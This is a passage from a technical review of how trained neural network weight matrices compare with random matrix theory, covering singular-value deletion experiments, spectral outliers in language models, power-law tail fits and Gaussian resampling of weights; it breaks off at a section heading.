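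The last test is of the singular vectors. In a random matrix, the entries of each vector look like draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.044 for $m = 512$, which physicists call the Porter–Thomas distribution. Thamm and colleagues tested every vector against it and averaged the p-values over groups of 15 neighbouring vectors. Most vectors passed, but those belonging to the largest singular values failed.

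They also computed the inverse participation ratio $\sum_i v_i^4$, which is large when a few entries dominate a vector. Multiplied by the vector length $m$, it is the kurtosis of the entries if their mean is zero, so a random vector of length 512 has a ratio of about 3/512. The ratio gave the same result for the large singular values.

The vector test and the Marchenko–Pastur fit can disagree. Rotating a trained matrix at random on both sides makes all its singular vectors pass the test as Gaussian, but leaves the outliers where they were. Conversely, a pattern too weak to produce an outlier might still distort some of the vectors.

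A network can also learn something that none of the four tests detects. A network that perfectly copies another network's random weights is an artificial example, but Thamm and colleagues also found a case in an image classifier. They trained a version of their network in the lazy regime, where the weights hardly move. It classified 50.4% of new images correctly, yet the matrix they examined looked random on all four tests. When they put that layer's initial weights back, accuracy fell to 42.3%, so the small changes to the layer had raised accuracy by about eight percentage points.

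Those changes became visible when Thamm and colleagues subtracted the initial matrix from the trained one. The difference had a few large singular values whose vectors were clearly not random. One would expect this of patterns below the threshold, which the initial noise hides until it is subtracted. The method needs the initial weights, which developers of released models seldom publish.

### Deleting singular values

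Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, $W = \sum_k \nu_k u_k v_k^{\mathsf T}$. Deleting a singular value means setting $\nu_k$ to zero, which removes the corresponding piece from the sum. If the network still performs as well as before, the piece was unnecessary.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, used this method on image networks. In the first layer of a network with 1,024, 512 and 512 hidden neurons, the singular vectors began to fail the randomness test at singular values above 2.3, which made up 14.3% of the total. The fitted Marchenko–Pastur curve ended at about 2, so the two criteria roughly agreed. Deleting singular values, smallest first, had little effect on accuracy until only the largest were left.

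They then trained networks on wrong labels, which a network can only memorise. For a convolutional layer trained on correct labels, they could delete about 90% of the singular values before training accuracy dropped sharply. When all the labels were random, they could delete only about 30%. The memorised labels therefore depended on intermediate singular values, even though their singular vectors looked random. A plausible reason is that memorising thousands of unrelated labels takes many patterns, each too weak to stand out.

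This suggests a way to remove memorised errors. With 40% of the labels shuffled, deleting about 90% of the singular values in the hidden layers raised accuracy on new images by up to 2.5 percentage points. The gain reached 6 points in some cases when Staats and colleagues also shrank the outliers to undo the upward push from the noise. For a square matrix with edge 2, that correction is

$$\theta = \frac{\nu + \sqrt{\nu^2-4}}{2},$$

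so an outlier at 3 goes back to 2.62. (Their preprint prints the general formula without a factor of $1/\sqrt2$, which Nishikawa and colleagues include.) In networks trained far beyond the point of perfect training accuracy, filtering did not help. Learned rules and memorised errors no longer occupied separate parts of the spectrum.

### Outliers at both ends in language models

The same group extended the analysis to language models in *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), which examined BERT (an older Google model), Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, query matrices had many singular values far above the Marchenko–Pastur range, while the attention-output matrices $W_o$ stayed much closer to it. This fits Ding's survey, where query and key entries were the least Gaussian.

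Staats and colleagues interpret the attention-output result as a sign that these matrices stay close to their random initialization. That is doubtful, at least for Pythia, because nearly all the matrices that Ding compared there changed by more than their initial size. A matrix can change a lot during training and still have a spectrum that looks random.

To find out whether the outliers have anything to do with the data, Staats and colleagues recorded the inputs that reach each matrix while the model reads text. The covariance matrix of these inputs has eigenvectors, which are the directions along which the inputs vary independently of one another. For each right singular vector $v_k$ of the weight matrix, they computed its largest dot product with any of these eigenvectors:

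$$O_k = \max_j\, v_k \cdot f_j.$$

In BERT's 768-dimensional space, unrelated directions would typically have an overlap of about 0.12. The singular vectors of a feed-forward matrix in BERT's block 10 had overlaps above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, exactly where singular values fell outside the Marchenko–Pastur range, and much lower overlaps in between. Llama's query matrix had the same pattern at the upper end. The attention-output matrix in Pythia's block 10 had neither outliers nor unusual overlaps.

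The feed-forward matrices of BERT and Pythia can have outliers below the random range because they are four times as long as they are wide. Their singular values all start well above zero, and training can then shrink particular directions relative to the rest. A small singular value means that the matrix produces little output for a given input along that direction, but the direction can still matter if its inputs are large. For example, an input of 10 multiplied by 0.2 contributes more than an input of 1 multiplied by 1. In a square matrix, the random range extends down to zero, so no outliers can lie below it.

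The small outliers also form late. In Pythia's block 10, the vectors with large singular values already overlapped with the inputs after 1,000 training steps, but the vectors with small singular values in the feed-forward matrices only developed this overlap towards the end of training.

Staats and colleagues then sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size, divided them into ten equal groups and deleted one group at a time from every matrix of a given type. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity the most for every type. For the query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank steadily as the deleted singular values got smaller. For the feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting a tenth from the middle.

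Earlier researchers disagreed about whether small singular values matter. Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement to fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions and deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time from every weight matrix, either before or after fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation between five random seeds, but deleting it afterwards caused a sharp drop. Deleting the largest tenth after fine-tuning left the model close to random guessing.

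Fine-tuning may store what it learns in the small singular values. Alternatively, a model may adapt to losing them during fine-tuning, which it can't do if they are removed afterwards. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A third condition would help, in which the small values are removed after fine-tuning and the model is then trained briefly again. Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning an aligned model (one trained to follow instructions and avoid harm) could undo its alignment, but they did not test this.

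### Removing the top of the spectrum

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted outliers in the attention matrices of 11 language models and found surprisingly many. In LLaMA-2-7B, the average query matrix had 1,519 outliers among its 4,096 singular values.

Most of these come from the way they estimated the noise. They treated the median of the squared singular values as the midpoint of the random range. For a square matrix with $\tilde\sigma = 1$, the squares range from 0 to 4, so the midpoint is 2, but the median is 0.65. The estimated noise variance is then a third of the true one, and the edge falls at 1.14 instead of 2. By this rule, 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix would count as outliers, as would 13% for a random matrix four times as long as it is wide.

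| Matrix | Singular values | Outliers reported per layer | Same rule on a random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B query | 4,096 | 1,519 | about 1,290 |
| LLaMA-2-7B value | 4,096 | 1,392 | about 1,290 |
| LLaMA-3-8B query | 4,096 | 1,535 | about 1,290 |
| LLaMA-3-8B key | 1,024 | 341 | about 140 |
| LLaMA-3-8B value | 1,024 | 219 | about 140 |

The number of outliers in the value matrices drops from 1,392 to 219, which Dewage and colleagues attribute to grouped-query attention. But random matrices of these shapes would show an even steeper drop. Query matrices still rank above value matrices after the correction for shape.

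Their deletion experiments have a similar problem. Deleting all the "outliers" from Mistral-7B lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 81.4% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give (25%). This deletion removed the largest singular values in the attention matrices, about a third of the total. In a random square matrix, the largest 31% account for about 72% of the sum of squared singular values, so hardly any network could be expected to keep working after such a deletion. For comparison, they deleted equally many singular values from below the cut, which removes far less of the matrix, but they did this on LLaMA models and not on Mistral. In LLaMA-2-7B, it lowered the HellaSwag score from 76.0% to 71.0% and the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 45.8% to 32.9%.

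Dewage and colleagues deleted 7,013 singular values from the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, about a fifth of the total, chosen at random from below the cut. The cut was too low and lay well inside the random range, so these values belonged to the bulk, apart from any below its lower edge. MMLU accuracy fell from 66.0% to 25.4%, which is no better than guessing. The bulk of these matrices therefore seems to be essential for answering exam questions. However, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell by only 3.3 points, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment with other random choices.

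Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, used better controls. They deleted only the top 1% of singular directions, or two in an attention head with 128, and compared this with edits that had the same spectrum but random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they edited nine layers, chosen in advance because their spectra were especially top-heavy.

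Removing the top directions from only the queries and keys lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 25.1 points, from 57.8% to 32.7%. The random edits lowered it by 2.6 points. Across four models and five reasoning benchmarks, removing the top directions did more damage than the average random edit in all 20 cases, and significantly more in 18. The learned directions themselves therefore matter, and the size of the deleted part cannot explain the damage.

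The same edit to queries and keys raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.10. Perplexity averages over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so it can miss damage that is obvious in multi-step reasoning. Deletion experiments that measure only perplexity, including those on Pythia, may therefore understate the damage. Shihab and colleagues also found that the queries and keys were not uniquely important. Deleting the top 1% from the feed-forward matrices lowered the GSM8K score by 17.2 points and lowered the MMLU score slightly more than the query and key edit did.

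### Can a random-looking bulk contain information?

Deletion experiments show which parts of a matrix a network depends on, but these aren't necessarily the parts that store what it learned. Staats and colleagues demonstrated this with two image networks. They trained all the layers of the first, which reached 53.5% accuracy. In the second, they froze the first two layers at their random initial values, and it reached 46%. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80% of their sum was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers dropped to random guessing.

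The frozen matrices were never trained, so their spectra were random by construction. The network still depended on them because its later layers had learned to use the particular mixture of inputs those matrices produce. Deleting LLaMA-3's bulk values could do damage for a similar reason, so the damage does not prove that training stored knowledge there. The memorised labels and the lazy network are better evidence that a random-looking matrix can contain learned information. The lazy-network experiment compared the trained weights with the initial ones, so the drop in accuracy must come from losing what the layer had learned.

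The Marchenko–Pastur law describes only a matrix's singular values, so even a complete match would leave most of the matrix unexamined. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 entries but only 512 singular values, and the singular vectors account for the rest. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) took OLMo 2 models that had finished general training and trained them further on specialised text such as mathematics. The singular values hardly changed, and restoring their earlier values while keeping the new singular vectors did not reduce the models' performance. A test of the singular values alone would have missed what the models learned at this stage, because it was in the singular vectors.

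The directions that changed most belonged to singular values in narrow peaks in the spectra of attention heads. The 1-billion-parameter model had these peaks after general training on 100 billion tokens but not after 20 billion. Neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a power law describes them.

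## Do the large singular values follow a power law?

In many large trained networks, the singular values thin out gradually, extending far beyond the sharp upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed that this tail follows a power law whose exponent reflects how well the network is trained. Later tests confirmed that the tail exists but rejected an exact power law in most of the layers examined. The exponent alone also predicts a network's accuracy poorly.

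### The claim

Researchers in this area usually work with the squared singular values, $x = \nu^2$. A spectrum has a power-law tail if its density above some threshold is

$$\rho(x) \propto x^{-\alpha},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. With $\alpha = 3$, doubling $x$ divides the density by 8 wherever in the tail one starts. No particular value of $x$ then separates noise from signal, as the edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law does.

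In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) fitted power-law exponents to 32 layers of pretrained image networks such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, and got values from 1.95 to 5.26. Over 80% of these layers and of 82 layers from language-processing networks had exponents between 2 and 4. By contrast, a Marchenko–Pastur curve described all but a few outliers in the spectrum of LeNet5, a digit-recognition network from the 1990s.

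They read the tail as a sign of strong correlations between weights. Training creates these correlations by itself, and they thought the correlations restrain the network much as an explicit penalty on large weights would. They called this heavy-tailed self-regularisation and speculated that all large, well-optimised networks have it. Martin and Mahoney (2019) add in a shorter version, *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, that they had since used the theory to predict trends in the test accuracy of pretrained networks.

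### Phases of training

Martin and Mahoney sort spectra into five phases and a failure state. They produced all five phases in one layer of a small image network by changing only the batch size:

| Phase | Spectrum | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur | 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | A little extra mass just above the edge | 100 |
| Bulk and spikes | Clearly separate outliers | 32 |
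| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs into a tail | below 32 |
| Heavy-tailed | No usable edge | 2 |
| Rank collapse | Many singular values near zero | (extreme weight penalty) |

Test accuracy rose as the batches got smaller, which they attributed to stronger self-regularisation. However, a batch size of 2 takes 250 times as many steps per pass through the data as a batch size of 500, and the learning rate stayed the same. With batches above about 100, even the training accuracy was lower, so those networks had learned less overall. The experiment shows that the spectrum and the accuracy change together, but not that the change in the spectrum causes the change in accuracy.

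### Heavy-tailed spectra from ordinary entries

One way to get a power-law spectrum is to draw independent entries from a power law. Suppose $P(|W_{ij}| > t)$ falls as $t^{-\mu}$. A single huge entry $w$ produces a singular value of about $|w|$, so $x \approx w^2$ and

$$P(x > s) \propto s^{-\mu/2}, \qquad \rho(x) \propto x^{-(1+\mu/2)}.$$

Hence $\alpha = 1 + \mu/2$. In an $N \times N$ matrix whose entries have variance 1, the Marchenko–Pastur edge lies at a singular value of $2\sqrt N$, and the number of entries beyond it grows roughly as

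$$N^2 \cdot N^{-\mu/2} = N^{2-\mu/2}.$$

For $\mu > 4$ this number shrinks to zero as the matrix grows. For $\mu$ between 2 and 4 it increases, but more slowly than $N$, so the tail holds a shrinking share of the spectrum. For $\mu < 2$ the variance is infinite and the Marchenko–Pastur law fails altogether. Martin and Mahoney use the same three classes and place most trained layers in the middle one. (They list a power law as its limiting spectrum, but entries with $\mu > 2$ have finite variance, so the limit is still the Marchenko–Pastur law.)

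They also stress that a heavy-tailed spectrum does not imply heavy-tailed entries, because correlations can produce the same tail. In an extreme case, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has squared singular values $x_k = \sqrt{1000/k}$, which follow a power law with $\alpha = 3$, and all its singular vectors are chosen at random. Each entry is a sum of a thousand small terms, so the histogram of the entries is nearly a perfect bell curve, with excess kurtosis within 0.001 of zero, even though the largest squared singular value is 31.6.

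Shuffling the entries distinguishes the two cases, as it does for single outliers. The tail survives if a few huge entries cause it, but not if correlations do. In this example, the shuffled matrix would follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with an edge at $x = 7.8$, and would no longer have the 16 values above that edge.

Martin and Mahoney shuffled the weights of their small image network, mainly to estimate the noise variance and to see how sharp the spectrum's edge should be in a matrix of that size. The shuffled spectrum fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law well, so the outliers in that layer came from the arrangement of the weights. But that layer had a random bulk with separate spikes, and they warn that shuffling is harder to interpret in the heavy-tailed phase. The same test would take little compute on a heavy-tailed layer of AlexNet. It would also be worth running on language models, since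 Ding found isolated, very large weights in every model where he could examine the tail.

### Why a straight line is not enough

A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but many other curves also look straight over a short range. For example, in an exponential tail where a share $e^{-x}$ of the values lies above $x$, this share falls from 13.5% to 1.8% between $x = 2$ and $x = 4$. A straight line on logarithmic axes can follow this curve with an error of at most 9%, barely visible on the plot, although the curve's true slope doubles from 2 to 4. The sign of a real power law is a line that stays straight over several factors of ten. In simulations by Martin and Mahoney, independent entries with $\mu = 1$ gave a line over five factors of ten, but with $\mu = 3$ most of the spectrum fitted into one or two.

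Thamm and colleagues therefore looked at the slope itself, using the Hill estimator. To calculate it, sort the squared singular values from largest to smallest, $x_{(1)} \ge x_{(2)} \ge \dots$, so that a share $k/N$ of them is at least $x_{(k)}$. Under a power law, this share falls as $x^{-(\alpha-1)}$. The slope between two neighbours, with its sign reversed, is

$$h_k = \frac{\ln\frac{k+1}{k}}{\ln\frac{x_{(k)}}{x_{(k+1)}}}.$$

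A single gap is very noisy, so the next step is to average $1/h_k$ over about 20 neighbours, invert the result and plot it against $x$. A power-law tail appears as a flat stretch at height $\alpha - 1$. The artificial matrix above has $h_k = 2$ for every $k$, while the estimate for the exponential tail keeps rising with $x$.

In AlexNet's second fully connected layer, the estimated exponent was not roughly constant over any range of singular values. In VGG19's third fully connected layer, it was about 1 for moderately large singular values but about 2 for the largest, so no single exponent described the tail.

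They supported this with a goodness-of-fit test. The test fits a power law to the data, measures the largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative curves, and repeats the procedure on 2,500 artificial samples drawn from the fitted law. The p-value is the share of artificial samples whose gap is at least as large as the real data's.

| Layer | Singular values | Fitted $\alpha$ | p-value | Power law |
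|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, layer 2 | 512 | 2.51 | 0.0019 | rejected |
| Small convolutional network, layer 2 | 300 | 2.14 | 0.96 | not rejected |
| AlexNet, fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 2.29 | 0.0004 | rejected |
| AlexNet, fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 2.25 | 0.0004 | rejected |
| AlexNet, fully connected 3 | 1,000 | 3.02 | 0.999 | not rejected |
| VGG19, fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 2.27 | 0.0011 | rejected |
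| VGG19, fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 2.19 | 0.0007 | rejected |
| VGG19, fully connected 3 | 1,000 | 2.07 | 0.059 | rejected |

The last layer narrowly passed the test, but a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted it significantly better.

For AlexNet and VGG19, these exponents are identical to Martin and Mahoney's, but the two groups disagree about whether the power law fits. Martin and Mahoney compared several curves to find which fitted best, and a power law can fit better than the others without fitting well.

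The rejections are probably stronger than they look. The artificial samples are independent draws, but Thamm and colleagues had found that the singular values of trained matrices repel one another, which spaces them more evenly. Evenly spaced values follow their underlying distribution more closely than independent draws do, so the test rejects a power law less often than it should. The even spacing may also explain the p-value of 0.999, which means that nearly every artificial sample fitted worse than the real data.

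However, with thousands of singular values, a test can reject a law that is nearly right. The errors here are moderate. Martin and Mahoney measured a largest gap between the curves of 5.3 percentage points in AlexNet's first fully connected layer and 3.7 in its second, compared with 1.9 in the third, where the law passed the test.

### The exponent as a summary

An exponent can be useful even if the law behind it is only approximate. For the $n$ values above a threshold $x_{\min}$, the usual estimate is

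$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(x_i/x_{\min})}.$$

The fraction is one divided by the average logarithmic distance above the threshold. It can be calculated for any spectrum and is a sensible measure of how far the large values spread out. Thamm and colleagues accept the exponent as a heuristic for comparing spectra.

If the tail is not an exact power law, the fitted exponent $\alpha$ depends on the threshold. For the exponential tail above, a threshold of 2 gives $\alpha = 3.8$ and a threshold of 4 gives $\alpha = 5.8$. The standard software chooses a threshold separately for each matrix, so two layers can differ in $\alpha$ only because their thresholds differ.

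### A family with an exponential cutoff

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, replace the power law with a family of spectra that Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney introduced in 2025. It starts from a joint density for the $N$ squared singular values of a $D \times N$ matrix:

$$q(x_1,\dots,x_N) \propto \prod_i x_i^{\frac b2(D-N+1)-1}\,e^{-\frac{bD}{2}x_i}\,\prod_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|^{\,b}.$$

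The last product makes the values repel one another, with strength $b$. For $b = 1$ this is exactly the density for a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. Now let the matrix grow while $\kappa = bN$ stays fixed, so that the repulsion gets weaker and weaker. The spectrum then approaches the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution,

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\beta\,(\beta x)^{c-a-1}\,e^{-\beta x}}{\Gamma(a+1)\,\Gamma(c)\,\left|U(a,\,1+a-c;\,-\beta x)\right|^2},$$

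with $a = \kappa/2$ and $c = \kappa/(2\gamma)$. Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $U$ is another standard special function, named after Francesco Tricomi. The matrix's shape fixes $\gamma = N/D$. That leaves $\kappa$, which controls the repulsion, and $\beta$, which sets the scale. In fits to real networks, a further parameter $\tau$ shifts the whole spectrum up to its smallest value.

The formula looks forbidding, but its mean is simply $\kappa/(2\gamma\beta)$, and from the first two moments its variance divided by the squared mean is

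$$\gamma\left(1 + \frac{2}{\kappa}\right).$$

For the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law this ratio is $\gamma$. At a given mean, a small $\kappa$ therefore spreads the spectrum out, and the spectrum approaches the ordinary law as $\kappa$ becomes very large.

For large $x$ the density behaves like

$$x^{\frac{\kappa}{2\gamma}+\frac{\kappa}{2}-1}\,e^{-\beta x},$$

which eventually falls faster than any power law. "Heavy-tailed" means only that the spectrum has no sharp edge. The family also places no requirement on the entries. With random singular vectors they can be nearly Gaussian, as in the example of the artificial matrix.

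Wilson and colleagues show close fits for layers of ResNet50 and the Pythia language models, but for some matrices they first removed the five largest and five smallest values, and the largest values give the most information about the tail. The joint density also conflicts with earlier measurements. With $\kappa = 10$ and 1,000 singular values, $b$ would be 0.01 and neighbouring values would hardly repel, but Thamm and colleagues found repulsion of the full Gaussian strength in all 22 matrices they tested. The family may describe the overall shape of a spectrum well, but the mechanism used to derive it cannot be literally right for matrices like these.

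### A free energy from the final layer

The same paper derives a measure of model quality that does not require fitting a tail. A network's final layer multiplies a list of $d$ features by a $d \times m$ matrix $W$ to produce $m$ outputs. The paper places a simple Gaussian prior on $W$ and averages the probability of the training targets, given the features, over draws from that prior. The negative logarithm of this average is the free energy, and a low value means that the features suit the task.

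Calculating it normally requires the training data. Let $\Phi$ hold the features of all training examples, one per row, and let $Y$ hold the targets. Under the Gaussian prior, the targets are Gaussian too, and the free energy depends on $\Phi\Phi^{\mathsf T}$ and $Y$. But if the network fits its training data exactly, then $\Phi W = Y$. If $W$ is also the smallest matrix that achieves this, one can recover $\Phi$ from $Y$ and $W$ and substitute it. Apart from terms that are the same for all models trained on the same data, what remains is

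$$F = \frac{\lambda}{2m}\,\mathrm{Tr}(W^{\mathsf T}W) - \frac{1}{2m}\ln\det(W^{\mathsf T}W) + \frac12\ln\frac{2\pi}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the width of the prior (a larger $\lambda$ means a narrower one). The trace is the sum of the squared singular values and the determinant is their product.

The derivation assumes a squared-error loss, an exact fit, more features than outputs, and features that span only $m$ dimensions over the whole training set. Image classifiers meet these conditions only roughly, at best. Language models generally don't fit their training text exactly, and they have more outputs than features. For language models, Wilson and colleagues use a version with $WW^{\mathsf T}$, which, strictly speaking, can be used to compare only models of the same width.

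The value of $\lambda$ that minimises $F$ is one divided by the average squared singular value. Inserting it gives

$$F = \text{constant} + \frac12\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the } x_i}{\text{geometric mean of the } x_i}.$$

This is lowest when all singular values are equal. A heavy tail raises it, and very small values raise it even more. For example, the values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 add 0.15 to the constant, while 0.01, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33 add 0.47, although both sets have a mean of 1.

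Despite the paper's title, this measure favours even spectra over heavy-tailed ones. This is consistent with the paper's theorem for the High-Temperature family, which shows that when the smallest singular values are near zero and the mean is at its best value, the free energy falls steadily as $\kappa$ rises and the spectrum approaches the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law. Wilson and colleagues reply that trained networks mostly cannot reach that law because they must also fit their data.

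### Which number tracks accuracy?

Wilson and colleagues compared the free energy with the exponent $\alpha$ and with $\alpha \ln x_{\max}$, which comes from the earlier work and also depends on the largest squared singular value. The table gives each quantity's rank correlation with accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the theories are right, all the correlations should be negative.

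| Image networks | $\alpha$ | $\alpha \ln x_{\max}$ | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older weights of DenseNet, ResNet and VGG | 0.54 | −0.87 | 0.48 |
| Current weights, eight families | 0.58 | 0.53 | −0.71 |
| Networks with dropout before the final layer | −0.08 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The exponent alone did not predict accuracy in any of the four groups, and in three of them, networks with lighter tails were more accurate. The combined measure did well on the older weights, but the exponent added nothing there, because the sum of squared singular values did well by itself (correlation −0.88). On the current weights, both correlations changed sign.

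The free energy works in only one of these groups, and the paper explained the failures only after the fact. Even the −0.71 may partly reflect the width of the final layer. With 1,000 outputs, a random matrix adds 0.46 to the constant if it has 1,024 features, as in DenseNet-121, and 0.15 if it has 2,048, as in ResNet50. Wider networks would therefore get a lower free energy even without training, and they are often more accurate. A fair test would compare each trained matrix with a random one of the same shape.

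For language models, the correlation was −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. Width can't explain these correlations, because its effect is small and in the opposite direction when there are far more outputs than features. But with only six models in each group, a random order would produce correlations at least this strong in the expected direction about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5.

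Within single training runs the agreement looks much better, with correlations above 0.92 between the free energy and the test loss for ResNet50 and two Pythia models. For ResNet50, much of this follows from how the researchers chose $\lambda$. Write $\bar x$ for the average squared singular value. The free energy then contains

$$\frac{\lambda\bar x}{2} - \frac12\ln\bar x,$$

which is lowest at $\bar x = 1/\lambda$. They set $\lambda$ to $1/\bar x$ at the epoch with the lowest test error, which puts the bottom of this curve at that epoch. If the weights grow or shrink steadily, the free energy will then fall and rise along with the test error. When they recalculated $\lambda$ at every epoch, the correlation for the image networks became very poor. They acknowledge that having to choose $\lambda$ afterwards is a limitation. The Pythia results held up under both choices, but the query and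 key matrices of the largest Pythia model had a strong correlation in the wrong direction in most layers.

### Which claims need an exact power law?

The claim that no scale separates signal from noise requires an exact power law. An exponential cutoff introduces such a scale, and in Martin and Mahoney's own comparisons, a power law with a cutoff was the preferred fit for 10 of their 32 image layers. Converting $\alpha$ into a tail index $\mu$ for a matrix of independent entries and using $\alpha$ to predict how the largest singular value grows with matrix size also require an exact power law.

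Many trained matrices have singular values far beyond the Marchenko–Pastur range, whatever curve the tail follows. Shuffling a matrix's entries can show, without fitting a curve, whether those values come from correlations or from a few huge entries. Ranking networks by the exponent $\alpha$ does not require an exact power law either, but it does require a common threshold and a correlation between $\alpha$ and accuracy that persists when developers update the weights. So far, $\alpha$ has not met the second requirement.

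## Drawing new weights from a Gaussian with learned covariance

A description of trained weights can be accurate but still leave out details needed to rebuild the network. The strictest test of a Gaussian model is therefore to fit it to the trained weights, draw new weights from it and check whether the new network works. Wide image networks of one special design come close to passing. Deeper standard networks have not passed so far, and nobody seems to have published results of this test for a transformer.

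### Why independent entries must fail

Fitting the simple Gaussian to a trained matrix keeps only a mean and a variance. The mean is usually near zero, so the new matrix is a random initialisation multiplied by a constant. In a ReLU network without biases, positive constants rescale the outputs without changing the ranking of the classes. The new network therefore performs like an untrained one, with about 10% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A nonzero mean would hardly help, because adding the same number to every entry adds the same response to the sum of the inputs in every neuron.

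### How a covariance can hold what a network learned

Suppose each neuron in a layer has two incoming weights, and the task depends on the sum of the two inputs but not on their difference. After training, the neurons' weights might follow a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A newly drawn neuron has weights $w = (2g_1 + g_2,\; g_1 + 2g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are independent standard normal numbers. For example, $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = -0.5$ give the weights $(1.5, 0)$. Each weight is Gaussian with variance 5, so a histogram of all the weights looks the same as it would for independent entries with that variance.

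The layer nevertheless treats its inputs very differently. If two inputs differ by $\delta$, a neuron's weighted sum changes by $w\cdot\delta$, and the average square of this change is $\delta^{\mathsf T}C\delta$:

| Difference between the inputs | With covariance $C$ | With independent entries |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), which changes the sum | 18 | 10 |
| (1, −1), which keeps the sum | 2 | 10 |

Later layers receive similar activations for inputs with equal sums. You couldn't learn this from one neuron. The neuron (1.5, 0), for example, responds equally to a difference of (1, 1), which changes the sum, and a difference of (1, −1), which doesn't. The pattern is in the covariance of the weights, so any large set of new draws has it too.

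### Aligning the layers

In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) modelled every layer of a trained network this way. In layer $j$ of a Gaussian "rainbow network", each neuron's incoming weights are a separate draw from a zero-mean Gaussian with learned covariance $C_j$.

The first layer is easy, because its inputs mean the same thing in every network. The second layer's inputs come from first-layer neurons, and the new draw has replaced all of those. A covariance between the weights on neurons 3 and 7 of the old network is meaningless in the new one. Reordering the neurons cannot fix this, since the new neurons have no exact counterparts among the old ones. (Hirst and Ramgoolam avoid the problem in their 13-parameter model by allowing only covariances that don't depend on the order of the neurons.)

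What does carry over is how similar the layer makes any two images. For a layer with $d$ neurons, the similarity of images $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\hat k(x,x') = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{act}(w_i\cdot x)\,\mathrm{act}(w_i\cdot x').$$

This is an average over independent draws, so it approaches a fixed value as the layer gets wider. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products can differ only by a rotation or reflection. There should therefore be an orthogonal matrix $A$ that turns the new layer's outputs $\hat\phi(x)$ into approximately the outputs $\phi(x)$ of a reference network. The best choice minimises the average of $\|A\hat\phi(x)-\phi(x)\|^2$ over the training images, and it has a closed form:

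$$\text{average of } \phi(x)\,\hat\phi(x)^{\mathsf T} = USV^{\mathsf T}, \qquad A = UV^{\mathsf T}.$$

For example, suppose the reference layer represents a cat as (1, 0) and a dog as (0, 1), while the new layer represents them as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). A neuron in the next layer with reference weights (1, 0) outputs 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog. Multiplying its weights by $A^{\mathsf T}$ turns them into (0.6, 0.8), which give the same outputs in the new network.

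This is compatible with ReLU's lack of rotational symmetry. Rotating a ReLU's inputs changes what the layer computes, but $A$ acts on its outputs, and the next weight matrix undoes the rotation before the next ReLU.

Guth and colleagues proved that the alignment error vanishes as the layers get wider. The guaranteed rate of decrease is slow, and close to zero for the kind of data spectra they measured, but the error in their trained networks still fell with width. The last few layers of the image network ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, were an exception, with an error about as large as the outputs even at the largest width.

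### From trained weights to new ones

If the trained matrix $W_j$ has $d_j$ rows, one per neuron, the estimated covariance is

$$\hat C_j = \frac{1}{d_j}W_j^{\mathsf T}W_j.$$

It refers to the trained network's own neurons. Let $R_{j-1}$ be the matrix that aligns the trained network's previous layer with the reference. The covariance in reference coordinates is then

$$C_j = R_{j-1}\,\hat C_j\,R_{j-1}^{\mathsf T},$$

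and one can average it over several trained networks.

The new network then takes shape one layer at a time, with $G_j$ a matrix of independent standard normal numbers:

1. Draw $W_1 = G_1C_1^{1/2}$.
2. Run the training images through this layer and compute its alignment $A_1$.
3. Draw $W_2 = G_2\,(A_1^{\mathsf T}C_2A_1)^{1/2}$, compute $A_2$, and continue in the same way to the last hidden layer $J$.
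4. Attach the reference network's classifier $\theta$, rotated to $A_J^{\mathsf T}\theta$.

The training images also set the mean and variance that the network uses to normalise each layer's outputs. The image labels affect the new network only through the covariances and the classifier.

### How well the sampled networks worked

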